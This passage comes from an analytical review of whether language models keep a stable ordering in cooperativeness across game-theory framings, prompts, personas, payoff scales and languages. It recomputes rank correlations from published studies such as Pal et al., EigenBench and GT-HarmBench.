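The inclination doesn't extend to every game that involves cooperating. *Who cooperates in repeated games* found that people's giving in the dictator game was not correlated with their cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either in the first round or overall. The two findings are compatible because repetition gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. A high cooperation rate in a repeated game may therefore come from generosity or from good planning. The same goes for language models, and many studies of them use repeated games.

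### Whether framings move everyone alike

The best-known human experiment on framing a prisoner's dilemma changed only the game's name. *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) compared the effect of the name with how well the players' reputations predicted their choices. Coconote's reading notes on the study, *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), describe two experiments. In the first, dormitory advisers at Stanford predicted which students would cooperate. Then 48 male undergraduates played seven rounds of a game introduced as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". In the second, Israeli Air Force instructors made predictions about their pilot trainees, who played five rounds under the name "Bursa Game" (after the stock exchange) or "Kommuna Game".

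Players cooperated more under the communal names, and the effect was far larger than the forecasters had expected. Players' reputations did not predict whether they cooperated.

Each student played under only one name, so the experiment can't show whether the more cooperative students in the Wall Street Game would also have been among the more cooperative in the Community Game. Their ranking could be exactly the same under both names even if the name greatly changed how much they cooperated overall. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dispositions hardly matter in such games. It does count against using reputation in place of measurement. A student who is considerate in a dormitory may be ruthless in a game, and a chatbot's friendly manner may be an equally poor guide to how it plays.

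Later experiments suggest that a game's name doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, list two studies that confirmed the effect of the Community label and four that did not find it. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), where one player in a group moved before the others, the effect was reversed, and players contributed more in the game named after Wall Street. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of each other. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a similar explanation for label effects in general, in which the name changes people's beliefs about whether the other player will cooperate, and those who cooperate only with cooperators act on those beliefs.

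If this explanation is right, a new name should shift some models more than others. A name that changes expectations has no effect on players who would cooperate, or defect, whatever they expected. For example, one model might cooperate half the time whatever it expects, while another cooperates 70 percent of the time when it expects cooperation and 30 percent when it doesn't. Renaming the game could then reverse which model cooperates more, although neither has changed its policy.

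Language models also shift unevenly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave four models moral choices preceded by short, irrelevant texts, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones made all four models less likely to make the moral choice, but by widely differing amounts. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action fell by an average of more than 30 percentage points from its level without added text. It was the only model that consistently did worse after pleasant texts as well. In a separate test on judging other people's actions, unpleasant texts made Qwen3-4B over 20 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong, while GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. Three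 of the four models are very small and all are now old, so current models may not shift by the same amounts.

The claim that framings move all models roughly alike is therefore probably false if taken literally. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument, because uneven shifts reverse the order of two models only if they are large enough to close the gap between them. This makes the argument much safer for models that are far apart than for neighbors in the ranking.

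### Stable policies that cross

A model could also have a lasting disposition that doesn't produce a stable ordering. Mischel asks readers to imagine two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward those with power over him, and the other does the opposite. Each is predictable, and the difference between them is surely part of their personalities, but which of them is more aggressive depends on who they are with.

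Mischel and Shoda describe a study that looked for such if-then patterns in children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how they behaved when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then compared each child's behavior with the average for that situation, which removes the level shifts. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less so when another child was friendly. Another child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when approached in a friendly way.

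To test whether the patterns were more than noise, the researchers split each child's encounters into two sets and correlated the child's profile in one with the profile in the other. Random patterns would give an average correlation of zero, but the averages were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. This means that part of the interaction, in the sense used for models, was a lasting feature of the child.

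Funder doesn't dispute that such patterns exist, but considers them a less reliable basis than general tendencies. In one study, the stability of people's overall levels of behavior was about 0.80, and that of their if-then patterns was about 0.30. Patterns are harder to measure because they are what remains after subtracting the general tendency, and more of that remainder is noise.

This objection limits what an unstable order can show, but it doesn't affect the argument from a stable order. Model C from the first section cooperated far more as a neighbor sharing a garden than as a firm setting prices. If cooperation between the firms means keeping prices high together, C may just be avoiding price-fixing, which would be a consistent policy and arguably a better one than cooperating with everybody. Mischel likewise argues that people do better when they distinguish between situations than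 when they respond to all of them alike.

Researchers can test for such policies in models more easily than in children. They can write many stories about firms and many about neighbors, split each set in half, and check whether each model's interactions in one half predict those in the other. If they do, the crossover reflects a policy; otherwise, it probably comes from noise or the quirks of particular wordings.

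### What makes a sample of framings fair

The order can also stay the same by luck. If orders were random, two models would stay in the same order across five framings one time in 16. Four models have 24 possible orders, so the chance that three framings all produce the same one is 1 in 576. Adding models or framings therefore quickly makes luck an unlikely explanation.

These odds assume independent framings, but ten stories about neighbors and gardens are closer to one framing than to ten. Mischel and Shoda faced this problem at the summer camp. Earlier studies had defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. But a child can be teased in either, and the teasing may matter more than where it happens. The researchers asked children and staff to describe other children and noted the conditions they included, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses".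 They based the five situations on the two features that stood out, which were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child.

Nobody knows yet which features of a framing most affect language models' behavior. Candidates include whether the other player appears as a partner or a rival and whether the payoffs are numbers or descriptions. A fair sample of framings would vary such features as well as the setting, and would cover the range of uses the conclusion is meant to apply to, because an ordering found only in friendly stories may not hold in other framings.

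### Other explanations for a stable order

Capability is probably the most serious alternative to disposition as an explanation for a stable ordering. A model that reasons well may recognize the same payoffs in every framing, work out that defecting earns more, and defect. A weaker model may follow the tone of the story and cooperate. The weaker model would then be more cooperative in every framing without giving any more weight to the other player's payoff.

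Experimenters can separate the two explanations by using some games that reward a selfish player for defecting and others that reward it for cooperating. Such a player should defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma but cooperate against the unforgiving strategy Grim if another round is likely enough. If one model is merely better than another at reasoning about its own benefit, it will cooperate less in the single round and more against Grim. If it cooperates more in both games, capability is a poor explanation. A response bias, such as a tendency to choose the first option, could still be responsible unless the experimenter shuffles the options and labels.

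A stable order could also arise because some models recognize the prisoner's dilemma more readily and repeat the textbook answer, which is to defect. Those models would defect more even in thinly disguised versions of the game. One way to check is to remove the hints step by step, as in the study of the "cooperative-override circuit". The order should weaken as the hints disappear if it comes from recognition, and survive if it comes from a disposition.

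Knowing which explanation is right matters most when conditions change. If the ordering comes from capability, it may reverse in a game where cooperating is the better strategy, or when a company releases a smarter version of the less capable model.

### Ranks, pairs and thresholds

A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the panel, while a disposition should belong to the model itself. Comparing models in pairs removes most of this problem, because adding a third model can't change whether model A cooperates more than model B. For each pair, researchers can report the share of framings in which A cooperates more. They also have to allow for the number of pairs, since some will keep the same order by chance. The 21 models that Kovač and colleagues tested would form 210 pairs, and if the models were ordered randomly in each framing, about 13 pairs would keep the same order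 across five framings.

"More cooperative than B" still describes a model only in relation to B. One remedy is to compare every other model with one fixed version of a reference model under each framing. Any shift in cooperation caused by the framing then cancels out to the extent that the reference model shares it, and results from different panels become comparable.

Comparing models with each other cannot show that any of them is cooperative enough. If three models cooperate in 6, 3 and 1 percent of their choices in every framing, their order is stable, but the most cooperative one defects 94 percent of the time. Model A cooperates more than Model B in both stories, but it would meet a minimum requirement of 70 percent cooperation only in the garden story.

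## Orderings when the prompt sets a goal or a persona

Goal instructions and personas test an ordering of models more severely than a new story does, because they give a model an aim. Pal and colleagues tested five models, all released in 2024 or 2025, under ten versions of the same prompt. One version had no instruction, and the other nine each added one sentence. Each model gave fifty answers per version in each of five situations (the first round and the four possible outcomes of a previous round).

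### The totals

Each model's score is its total number of cooperative answers across the five situations, out of 250. Pal and colleagues publish the counts but not these totals, so the totals below and the correlations between them are new calculations.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 113 | 100 | 177 | 190 |
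| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0 | 12 | 15 | 154 | 100 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| "Think about winning" | 0 | 11 | 0 | 125 | 100 |
| "Play like a pro" | 155 | 117 | 105 | 167 | 100 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 250 | 202 | 250 | 230 | 204 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 200 | 240 | 226 | 200 | 191 |
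| "Think about fair outcomes" | 200 | 248 | 203 | 201 | 199 |
| "Be a saint" | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 199 |

None of the models is close to invariant. Claude covers the whole scale, from 0 to 250.

The order isn't stable either. In column order, the models rank 1, 4, 5, 3 and 2 without an instruction, and 5, 4, 3, 1 and 2 under "Maximize your own number of points". The squared rank differences sum to 24, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 24)/(5 × 24) = −0.2. The no-instruction order correlates at −0.8 with the order under "Think about fair outcomes" and at 0.2 with the order under "Play like a pro". With five models, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance, so the individual totals are more informative.

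The near-complete reversal implied by the −0.8 correlation depends on near-ties. Under the fairness instruction, Gemini is at 248 and the other four models are between 199 and 203, so a handful of different answers could have put those four in any order. If Gemini stayed first and the others were reordered, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.9 to 0.4. Treating the four as tied gives −0.35.

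The correlation of −0.2 is milder, but it reflects a much larger change. Claude goes from 10 answers ahead of Llama to 100 behind, and from 23 ahead of GPT-5 to 154 behind. Both reversals come from Claude's reaction alone. Without Claude, the correlation for the remaining four models is 0.6.

Under "Play like a pro", Llama drops from second place to last, and excluding it raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8. The drop may have little to do with professionalism, because Llama also falls to 100 when the prompt says only that the game ends with probability 0.01 after each round. In that version, the other four models keep exactly the same order as with no instruction. Llama's score of 190 therefore seems to depend on one particular prompt.

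### Competitive and cooperative instructions

The model orderings under the four competitive instructions are much more similar to one another than to the ordering under the bare prompt. If tied models share their average rank, the correlations between these four orderings range from 0.78 to 1. GPT-5 and Llama rank above Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o under all four instructions. That split accounts for nearly all of the similarity, since Llama leads GPT-5 under two of the instructions and trails it under the other two, while the other three models never get above 15.

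The four cooperative instructions agree less well, with correlations from −0.21 to 0.97. Under these instructions all five models cooperate almost every time in four of the five situations. What separates them is how they respond after they have cooperated and the other player has defected. Here Claude and Gemini trade places almost completely:

| Cooperative answers after being exploited, out of 50 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
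|---|---|---|
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 0 | 48 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 50 | 2 |

Claude may take "do not exploit" to rule out any defection, even in retaliation, while Gemini may take it to rule out only unprovoked defection. The fairness instruction would have the opposite effect if Claude treats retaliation as fair and Gemini treats forgiveness as fair. The counts can't confirm this, because the models gave no reasons, but they show that two instructions similar in spirit can produce opposite orderings of the models.

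Averaging over each group of four instructions shows a broader pattern:

| | Average under competitive instructions | Average under cooperative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 225 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 235 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 232 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 220 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 198 |

GPT-5 and Llama cooperate most under competitive instructions and least under cooperative ones. Scores rise from competitive to cooperative instructions by about 225 to 230 points for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but by only 148 for GPT-5 and 120 for Llama. When the scores are plotted as reaction norms, the lines that start lowest rise most steeply. In the simulated animals, this pattern preserved the order worst.

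### First moves or all five situations

The totals weight the five situations equally, and that choice affects the results. If only first moves are counted, the correlation with the no-instruction order rises from −0.2 to 0.41 for "Maximize your own number of points" and from 0.2 to 0.79 for "Play like a pro". For "Think about fair outcomes", the correlation can't be computed because every model cooperates in all fifty first moves.

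First moves show how a model treats a player it knows nothing about. The totals mostly show how it behaves after somebody has defected, which may never happen in actual play. Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other in all 15 pairings, including copies of the same model. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, so the usual cooperation rate would put all five at 100 percent. The order of the models' totals without an instruction depends almost entirely on situations that never arose in these games.

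Under the prompt "Maximize your own number of points", GPT-5 and Llama both always cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so both would cooperate throughout against tit-for-tat. GPT-5's total is 54 higher because it cooperates more often after it has defected itself. Against a program that always defects, GPT-5's answers imply a cooperation rate of about 46 percent over ten rounds, compared with 10 percent for Llama's. Someone could reasonably ignore this difference only if they expect the other player to be cooperative.

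### Following an instruction or having a disposition

The crossovers may not reflect how cooperative the models are, since a model that defects after being told to exploit the other agent has done what it was asked. Pal and colleagues also instructed every model, in all ten versions, to "Follow specified goals", which would naturally bring out differences in obedience.

The averages fit this explanation fairly well. A model with a stronger disposition to cooperate than another should resist competitive instructions more and follow cooperative ones at least as readily, so it should be more cooperative in both columns. A model that is simply more obedient should be less cooperative in the competitive column and more cooperative in the cooperative one. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each show this second pattern when compared with either GPT-5 or Llama. Only the pairs among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o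 keep the same order in both columns, and their competitive averages are at most 6 points apart.

Obedience doesn't explain every difference between the models, though, because an instruction can leave open how to carry it out. "Maximize your own number of points" doesn't tell a model to defect. In a game of several rounds, two players who always defect earn 1 point each per round, while two players using Grim earn 3. Llama's answers under this instruction match Grim exactly, and GPT-5 also starts by cooperating and keeps cooperating after both players cooperate. Both models may be following the instruction as faithfully as Claude, which always defects, but with a better plan. They may also expect more cooperation from the other player.

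The instruction "Try to get more points than the other agent," by contrast, removes the reason to cooperate in a repeated game, so Llama's 101 under it looks more like weak compliance or a mistake than kindness. How models rank under a goal instruction reflects a mix of obedience, strategic skill and how each model interprets the words, and that mix varies by instruction.

Whether this counts against a disposition depends on how much the disposition is supposed to explain. If it is only a default, meaning what a model does when nobody gives it an aim, goal instructions don't test it. Payoff-equivalent framings are a better test because they don't change the aim. But the argument in the previous section rests on the assumption that the disposition contributes to a model's choices in every framing. That is hard to maintain for Claude, since adding one sentence to the prompt takes it from 200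 to 0.

The stronger assumption is also the one that matters to a company that wants a model to negotiate for it. The company will probably state a goal, so it needs the ranking under that goal. If it chose Claude over GPT-5 because Claude was more cooperative under the bare prompt, and then told Claude to maximize its points, it would get the less cooperative of the two models.

Experimenters could better separate obedience from disposition by dropping the standing instruction to follow goals and varying the strength of a request from a mild hint to a firm order. A model with a cooperative disposition should need a stronger request to defect than to forgive, while an obedient model should respond to weak requests for either.

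### Models in character

Persona prompts raise the same problem, since a character usually has aims. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep tendencies of their own when they play different characters. They paired each of five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with each of five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The 25 combinations answered open-ended questions from Reddit. They also judged pairs of answers against a list of criteria for kindness, without knowing who had written them. Each combination's score summarizes these judgments, with more weight on judges that scored well themselves.

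Chang and colleagues attribute 79 percent of the variance in the scores to the persona and 21 percent to the model. They conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts. For an ordering of the models, though, the important quantity is the interaction, and the two percentages don't show it separately. The appendix splits the variance like this:

*total variance = variance of the models' averages + average variance within a model*

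The first term is the model's share. The second measures how much each model's scores vary around its own average as the persona changes. Chang and colleagues attribute all of the second term to the persona, but it also includes the interaction between model and persona, plus any noise. The 79 percent could therefore come entirely from personas shifting every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the models in the same order under all five personas, or mostly from interaction, with a different order for each persona. The consistency coefficient would be 1 in the first case and about 0.01 if the whole 79 percent were interaction and noise.

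It can be so low because 21 percent isn't much more than chance would produce. If somebody shuffled the 25 scores at random among the combinations, differences between the models' averages would still account for 4/24 of the variance on average, or about 17 percent. The case for lasting dispositions depends on how much of the remaining variance is a shift common to all the models, which anyone with the 25 scores could calculate.

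In another experiment by Chang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, was the least loving of four models in their default state, scoring 1426 while the others scored 1434 to 1468. A prompt describing a loving character raised its score to 1579, well above the others' default scores. A ranking of models in their default state would therefore not predict their order if only some of them were later given a persona.

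Without personas, the order was more stable when the questions changed. Chang and colleagues scored the same five models on the Reddit questions, on moral dilemmas about AI, and on requests that volunteers wrote for chatbots. Gemini came first on all three sets. The rank correlations, calculated from the published scores, are 0.7 between the Reddit questions and the dilemmas, 0.5 between the Reddit questions and the requests, and 0.9 between the dilemmas and the requests. GPT 4.1 was third on the Reddit questions and last on the other two sets.

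All these scores measure how kind a model's written answers seem to other models. None of the models had points to gain or lose, so the results don't show which would cooperate more in a game. Rankings within EigenBench also depend on how kindness is measured. In a larger panel of eight models, Claude 4 Sonnet rated its own kindness lowest but came third in the judgments, while Grok 4 gave itself a perfect rating and came sixth.

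### The same persona in a different layout

Ye and colleagues did measure play. In their prisoner's dilemma matches, a model and its copy had the same strategic persona, written as prose, as a bullet list or as a table. With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of its choices. With the bullet list it cooperated in 23.0 percent. The changes for all four models, in percentage points, were:

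| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullet list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullet list to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The prose version differs slightly in wording from the other versions. The list and the table use nearly the same phrases and differ mainly in layout. Obedience can't easily explain the result, because GPT-5.2 had the same goal in both versions, but its cooperation rate was 74 points higher in one.

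These interactions are very large, but the changes alone don't show whether the models switched order. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek switched order between the prose and the bullet list if DeepSeek's rate with the prose persona was between about 24 and 98 percent. The evidence is against a switch between GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, since GPT-5.2 was ahead with both the bullet list and the table. Claude Haiku lost 77.7 points with the bullet list, so its rate there was at most 22.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for GPT-5.2, although that gap could be too small to mean anything. With the table, Claude Haiku's rate was at most 86 percent, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.2.

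Sensitivity to layout doesn't seem to be a stable trait either. When the four models are ranked by how much they changed, the correlation between the rankings for the bullet list and the table is exactly zero. GPT-5.2 reacted strongly to the list and hardly at all to the table, while Gemini reacted about equally to both. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper on the same simulations, that researchers should measure robustness separately for each claim and each model. The lack of correlation here supports their argument, though four models is a very small sample.

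The effect of switching from prose to a table also depends on the opponent. The switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 1.2 percentage points when it played its copy, but by an average of 58.9 percentage points against four simple programs. A test against the copy alone would have shown almost no effect. Against the program that always cooperates, Ye and colleagues report that the table persona earned 2.00 more points per round than the prose one, which is the full difference between cooperating in every round and defecting in every round.

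## Orderings when only the description of the game changes

New stories, units and languages leave a model's task more or less alone, so they test an ordering more directly than goal instructions do.

### Dangerous dilemmas with and without their stories

The largest comparison is GT-HarmBench. Cobben and colleagues started from a public list of about 1,600 risks from AI. GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involve several parties, matched them to simple two-player games, and wrote a roughly 300-word story for each player. It then filtered the results, leaving 1,535 scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 stag hunts. In one dilemma, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial at different hospitals each decide whether to explain the risks properly or push patients to sign.

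Fifteen models answered each scenario twice, once for each player. The score is the share of scenarios in which the two answers produce the highest combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, both answers must be cooperative. This measure is stricter than a cooperation rate, since a model that cooperates independently in 70 percent of its choices would score only 49 percent, but it should rarely change the models' order. Each game has a single round and the prompt doesn't identify the other player, so the models aren't responding to different opponents.

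Adding payoff numbers to the stories lowered the average score across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points for the 14 models tested with and without them. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B each lost 15 to 30 points. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose.

The individual scores appear only in a chart, but these ranges are enough to order many pairs of models. Over the two games combined, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet scored 82 to 85 percent on the plain stories. The models that lost 15 points or more had all scored 76 percent or less, so adding the numbers widened those gaps without changing the order. Some other pairs almost certainly switched places. Gemini 3 Flash led Gemini 3 Pro by 50 percent to 40 on the plain stories, then lost at least 15 points. Qwen3 8B led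 Grok by 31 percent to 25, then fell while Grok rose.

Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories altogether, leaving a table of payoffs and two moves called "Action A" and "Action B". They publish the change in each model's score for 14 models. Adding these changes to the story scores gives the following percentages:

| | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Prisoner's dilemma, bare | Stag hunt, story | Stag hunt, bare | Chicken, story | Chicken, bare |
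|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 0 | 70 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 8 | 84 | 22 | 87 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 29 | 72 | 43 | 88 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 0 | 79 | 1 | 71 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 | 72 | 92 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 0 | 39 | 27 | 89 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 | 31 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 0 | 64 | 52 | 66 | 85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 47 | 89 | 93 |
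| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 0 | 85 | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 85 | 88 | 91 | 93 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 0 | 38 | 59 | 44 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 0 | 26 | 32 | 87 | 85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 0 | 20 | 37 | 54 | 92 |

In the bare prisoner's dilemma, both answers were defections in 91.2 percent of games on average. Twelve of the 14 models score zero, so there is little order to compare. Of the 91 pairs of models, 66 are tied, 22 keep the order they had in the stories and 3 reverse. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.50, but it depends entirely on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the only models above zero.

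Even GPT-4o's lead may not mean much, because the model may have been close to guessing. It cooperated in both answers in 29 percent of the bare games and defected in both in 30 percent. Coin flips would produce each of these outcomes 25 percent of the time.

The ties show that Claude Opus's lead depends on having a story, since it never cooperated without one but did almost every time it had one. The models' scores on the stories range from 2 to 98 percent, so the ties don't mean that the models are equally cooperative in general.

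The stag hunt is a better test because the scores are well spread out in both versions. The rank correlation is only 0.09, so the order in the stories barely predicts the order in the bare games. Much of the mismatch comes from the two Llama models, which fall from near the top to the last two places. Without them, the correlation is 0.52.

Llama 3.2 3B seems to give the same label regardless of the payoffs. GT-HarmBench includes a simple check in which one option is best for each player whatever the other does. The model got this right every time when the check was presented as a story and never when it was presented as a bare game. Its low score in the bare stag hunt therefore probably doesn't reflect caution or selfishness.

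In Chicken, the rank correlation is 0.85. This mostly reflects a gap between eight models that score between 92 and 94 percent in the bare version and a lower-scoring group that includes both Qwen models. Grok is the main exception to this split, rising from 54 percent to 92. The order within the top eight means little, because their scores differ by only a point or two.

### What the stories add

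The stories also involve people whom the payoff table leaves out, such as the patients in the drug trial. A model could refuse to pressure the patients even if it gave no weight to the other psychiatrist's career, so the models' order in the stories may partly reflect how much weight they give to outsiders.

Claude Sonnet fits this explanation. It scored 75 percent on the dilemma stories, and its score barely changed when the numbers were added but fell to zero when the story was removed. When Cobben and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of four models, Claude Sonnet reasoned in terms of equilibria or dominant strategies (moves that are best whatever the other player does) more often than the other three. It probably recognized many of the dilemmas without the numbers and cooperated anyway because of the story's content.

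The GPT-5 models responded to the payoff numbers even when the story was still in the prompt. Cobben and colleagues suggest that explicit payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. If so, the models differ in at least two ways, namely how much a story's stakes affect their choices and how easily a payoff table weakens that effect. A ranking based on one version of the game cannot separate these differences.

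These scores average over hundreds of stories, so they don't show whether the models rank in the same order on different kinds of story. Researchers could check by ranking the models separately on stories about medicine, elections and weapons.

### Business meetings and friends

An older experiment compares individual stories directly. In 2024, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari published results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long out of date. Each model made 300 choices for every combination of game and story. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reuse two of the five stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. They read the cooperation rates off the published charts, so small differences are unreliable. The rates for the prisoner's dilemma are:

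| | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |

The order of the three models reverses completely, giving a rank correlation of −1. With only three models, a full reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The individual counts are more convincing. In the business meeting, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 26 times and GPT-4 never did. With friends, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 97 times and GPT-4 about 296. These differences are too large to come from misreading a chart.

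The least cooperative models reacted most to the change, just as the lowest lines rose most steeply among the simulated animals. GPT-4 may simply have had a consistent policy of competing in business and cooperating with friends.

GPT-3.5's lead in the business meeting doesn't look like generosity, because its choices seem to have depended little on the payoffs. The experiment also included a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Under the business story, GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19 percent of its choices in that game, while GPT-4 cooperated every time.

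The models' order changed less where their cooperation rates were further apart. In the stag hunt, GPT-3.5 cooperated least in both stories, 17 percent of the time in the business meeting and 34 percent with friends. The other two models cooperated at least 57 percent of the time in the business meeting and almost 100 percent with friends. Those two swapped places between the stories, but with friends they differed by only one choice.

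Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also shrink all the shifts by 30 percent to see whether framing still matters under a cautious assumption. It does, but this adds no new evidence about how the models rank, since they ran no models themselves.

### A public goods game as a community project

Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini kept the same order when *Corrupted by Reasoning* described its public goods game as a community project. This was an easy test, because the two were at opposite ends of the nine model versions in the main experiment, where their contributions differed by more than 13 of the 20 tokens available per round.

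o1-preview and the low-effort version of o3-mini contributed almost the same amount, 9.24 and 9.28 tokens, so either could have ranked higher in a test comparing them, and the result would have meant little. Pairs with a moderate gap would be the most informative, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 14.3 tokens and the medium-effort version of o3-mini at 11.1.

Some features of the game could also sustain the difference in cooperation between the two models. Seven copies of a model played together for 15 rounds, and in each round a copy could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama joined almost every time and o1-mini 28 percent of the time. Once a group of copies is cooperating, each copy has more reason to continue, so a small initial difference can grow. A single narrative run can't show how much of the final gap comes from the models' inclinations.

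### The same dilemma in other units

Multiplying every payoff by the same number is like stating a price in cents instead of dollars. The prompt contains different numbers, but game theory treats the game as unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. Each model played a copy of itself for ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, listed the outcomes as penalties and asked the player to minimize its total penalty. Ranking the models by their published cooperation rates gives:

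| Payoffs multiplied by | Models from most to least cooperative (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gemini 79, Qwen 48, GPT 44, Claude 41, Grok 27 |
| 0.1 | Gemini 69, GPT 54, Qwen 49, Grok 44, Claude 38 |
| 0.25 | Gemini 87, Grok 82, GPT 64, Qwen 46, Claude 37 |
| 0.5 | Gemini 80, Grok 63, GPT 60, Qwen 43, Claude 43 |
| 1 | Grok 81, Gemini 77, GPT 58, Claude 45, Qwen 42 |
| 2 | Grok 91, Gemini 71, GPT 64, Claude 44, Qwen 43 |
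| 5 | Grok 86, Gemini 70, GPT 68, Claude 42, Qwen 42 |
| 10 | Grok 88, Gemini 75, GPT 63, Claude 44, Qwen 42 |
| 100 | Gemini 73, GPT 66, Grok 65, Claude 41, Qwen 40 |
| 1,000 | Grok 87, Gemini 68, GPT 65, Qwen 41, Claude 40 |

Kendall's *W* for the ten orders is 0.65, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.61. Grok causes most of the disagreement. It is last at the smallest multiplier and first at five of the six multipliers of 1 or more. Without Grok, *W* is 0.84, and most of the remaining changes in order are between Claude and Qwen, whose rates are within 4 points of each other at multipliers of 0.5 or more.

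Gemini is more cooperative than GPT, Qwen and Claude at every multiplier. How Grok compares with the other four depends on the multiplier. Grok would appear to be the least cooperative of the five in a test with payoffs of a few cents, written as fractions of a dollar, but probably the most cooperative in a test with whole dollars.

Playing against a copy may exaggerate such differences, but it doesn't explain Grok's swing, because Grok's cooperation already varied by 76 percentage points across the multipliers in the first round, before it had seen any moves.

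The rates also combine two groups of players. Half were told "You are cooperative" and half were told "You are selfish". Qwen cooperated in 7 percent of its choices when told it was cooperative and 80 percent when told it was selfish. The study suggests that the crime story caused this, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner or with the police. Qwen may have interpreted "cooperative" as helping the police, which in this game means defecting.

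This changes the order considerably. At multipliers of 0.25 and above, the study's averages imply that Qwen ranks last (about 8 percent) among players told they are cooperative and second (about 76 percent) among those told they are selfish. The correlation between the two orders is only 0.2. The overall score that puts Qwen near the bottom of the table averages these two very different results, and a different cover story might remove the ambiguity that produced them.

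### The same dilemma in other languages

The study ran every condition in five languages. Averaging the published rates over the ten multipliers gives these cooperation rates, in percent:

| | Gemini | Grok | GPT | Qwen | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71 | 74 | 80 | 46 | 41 |
| French | 73 | 80 | 66 | 37 | 43 |
| Vietnamese | 76 | 84 | 57 | 47 | 24 |
| Chinese | 71 | 60 | 55 | 46 | 57 |
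| Arabic | 84 | 59 | 46 | 42 | 42 |

Each of three models comes first in at least one language. The orderings still agree fairly well across languages (Kendall's *W* is 0.74, for an average rank correlation of 0.67) because the models fall into two groups. Gemini, Grok and GPT are ahead of Qwen and Claude in every language except Chinese, where Claude passes GPT by less than 3 points. The order within the groups is much less reliable. For example, GPT leads Gemini by 9 points in English but trails it by 38 in Arabic.

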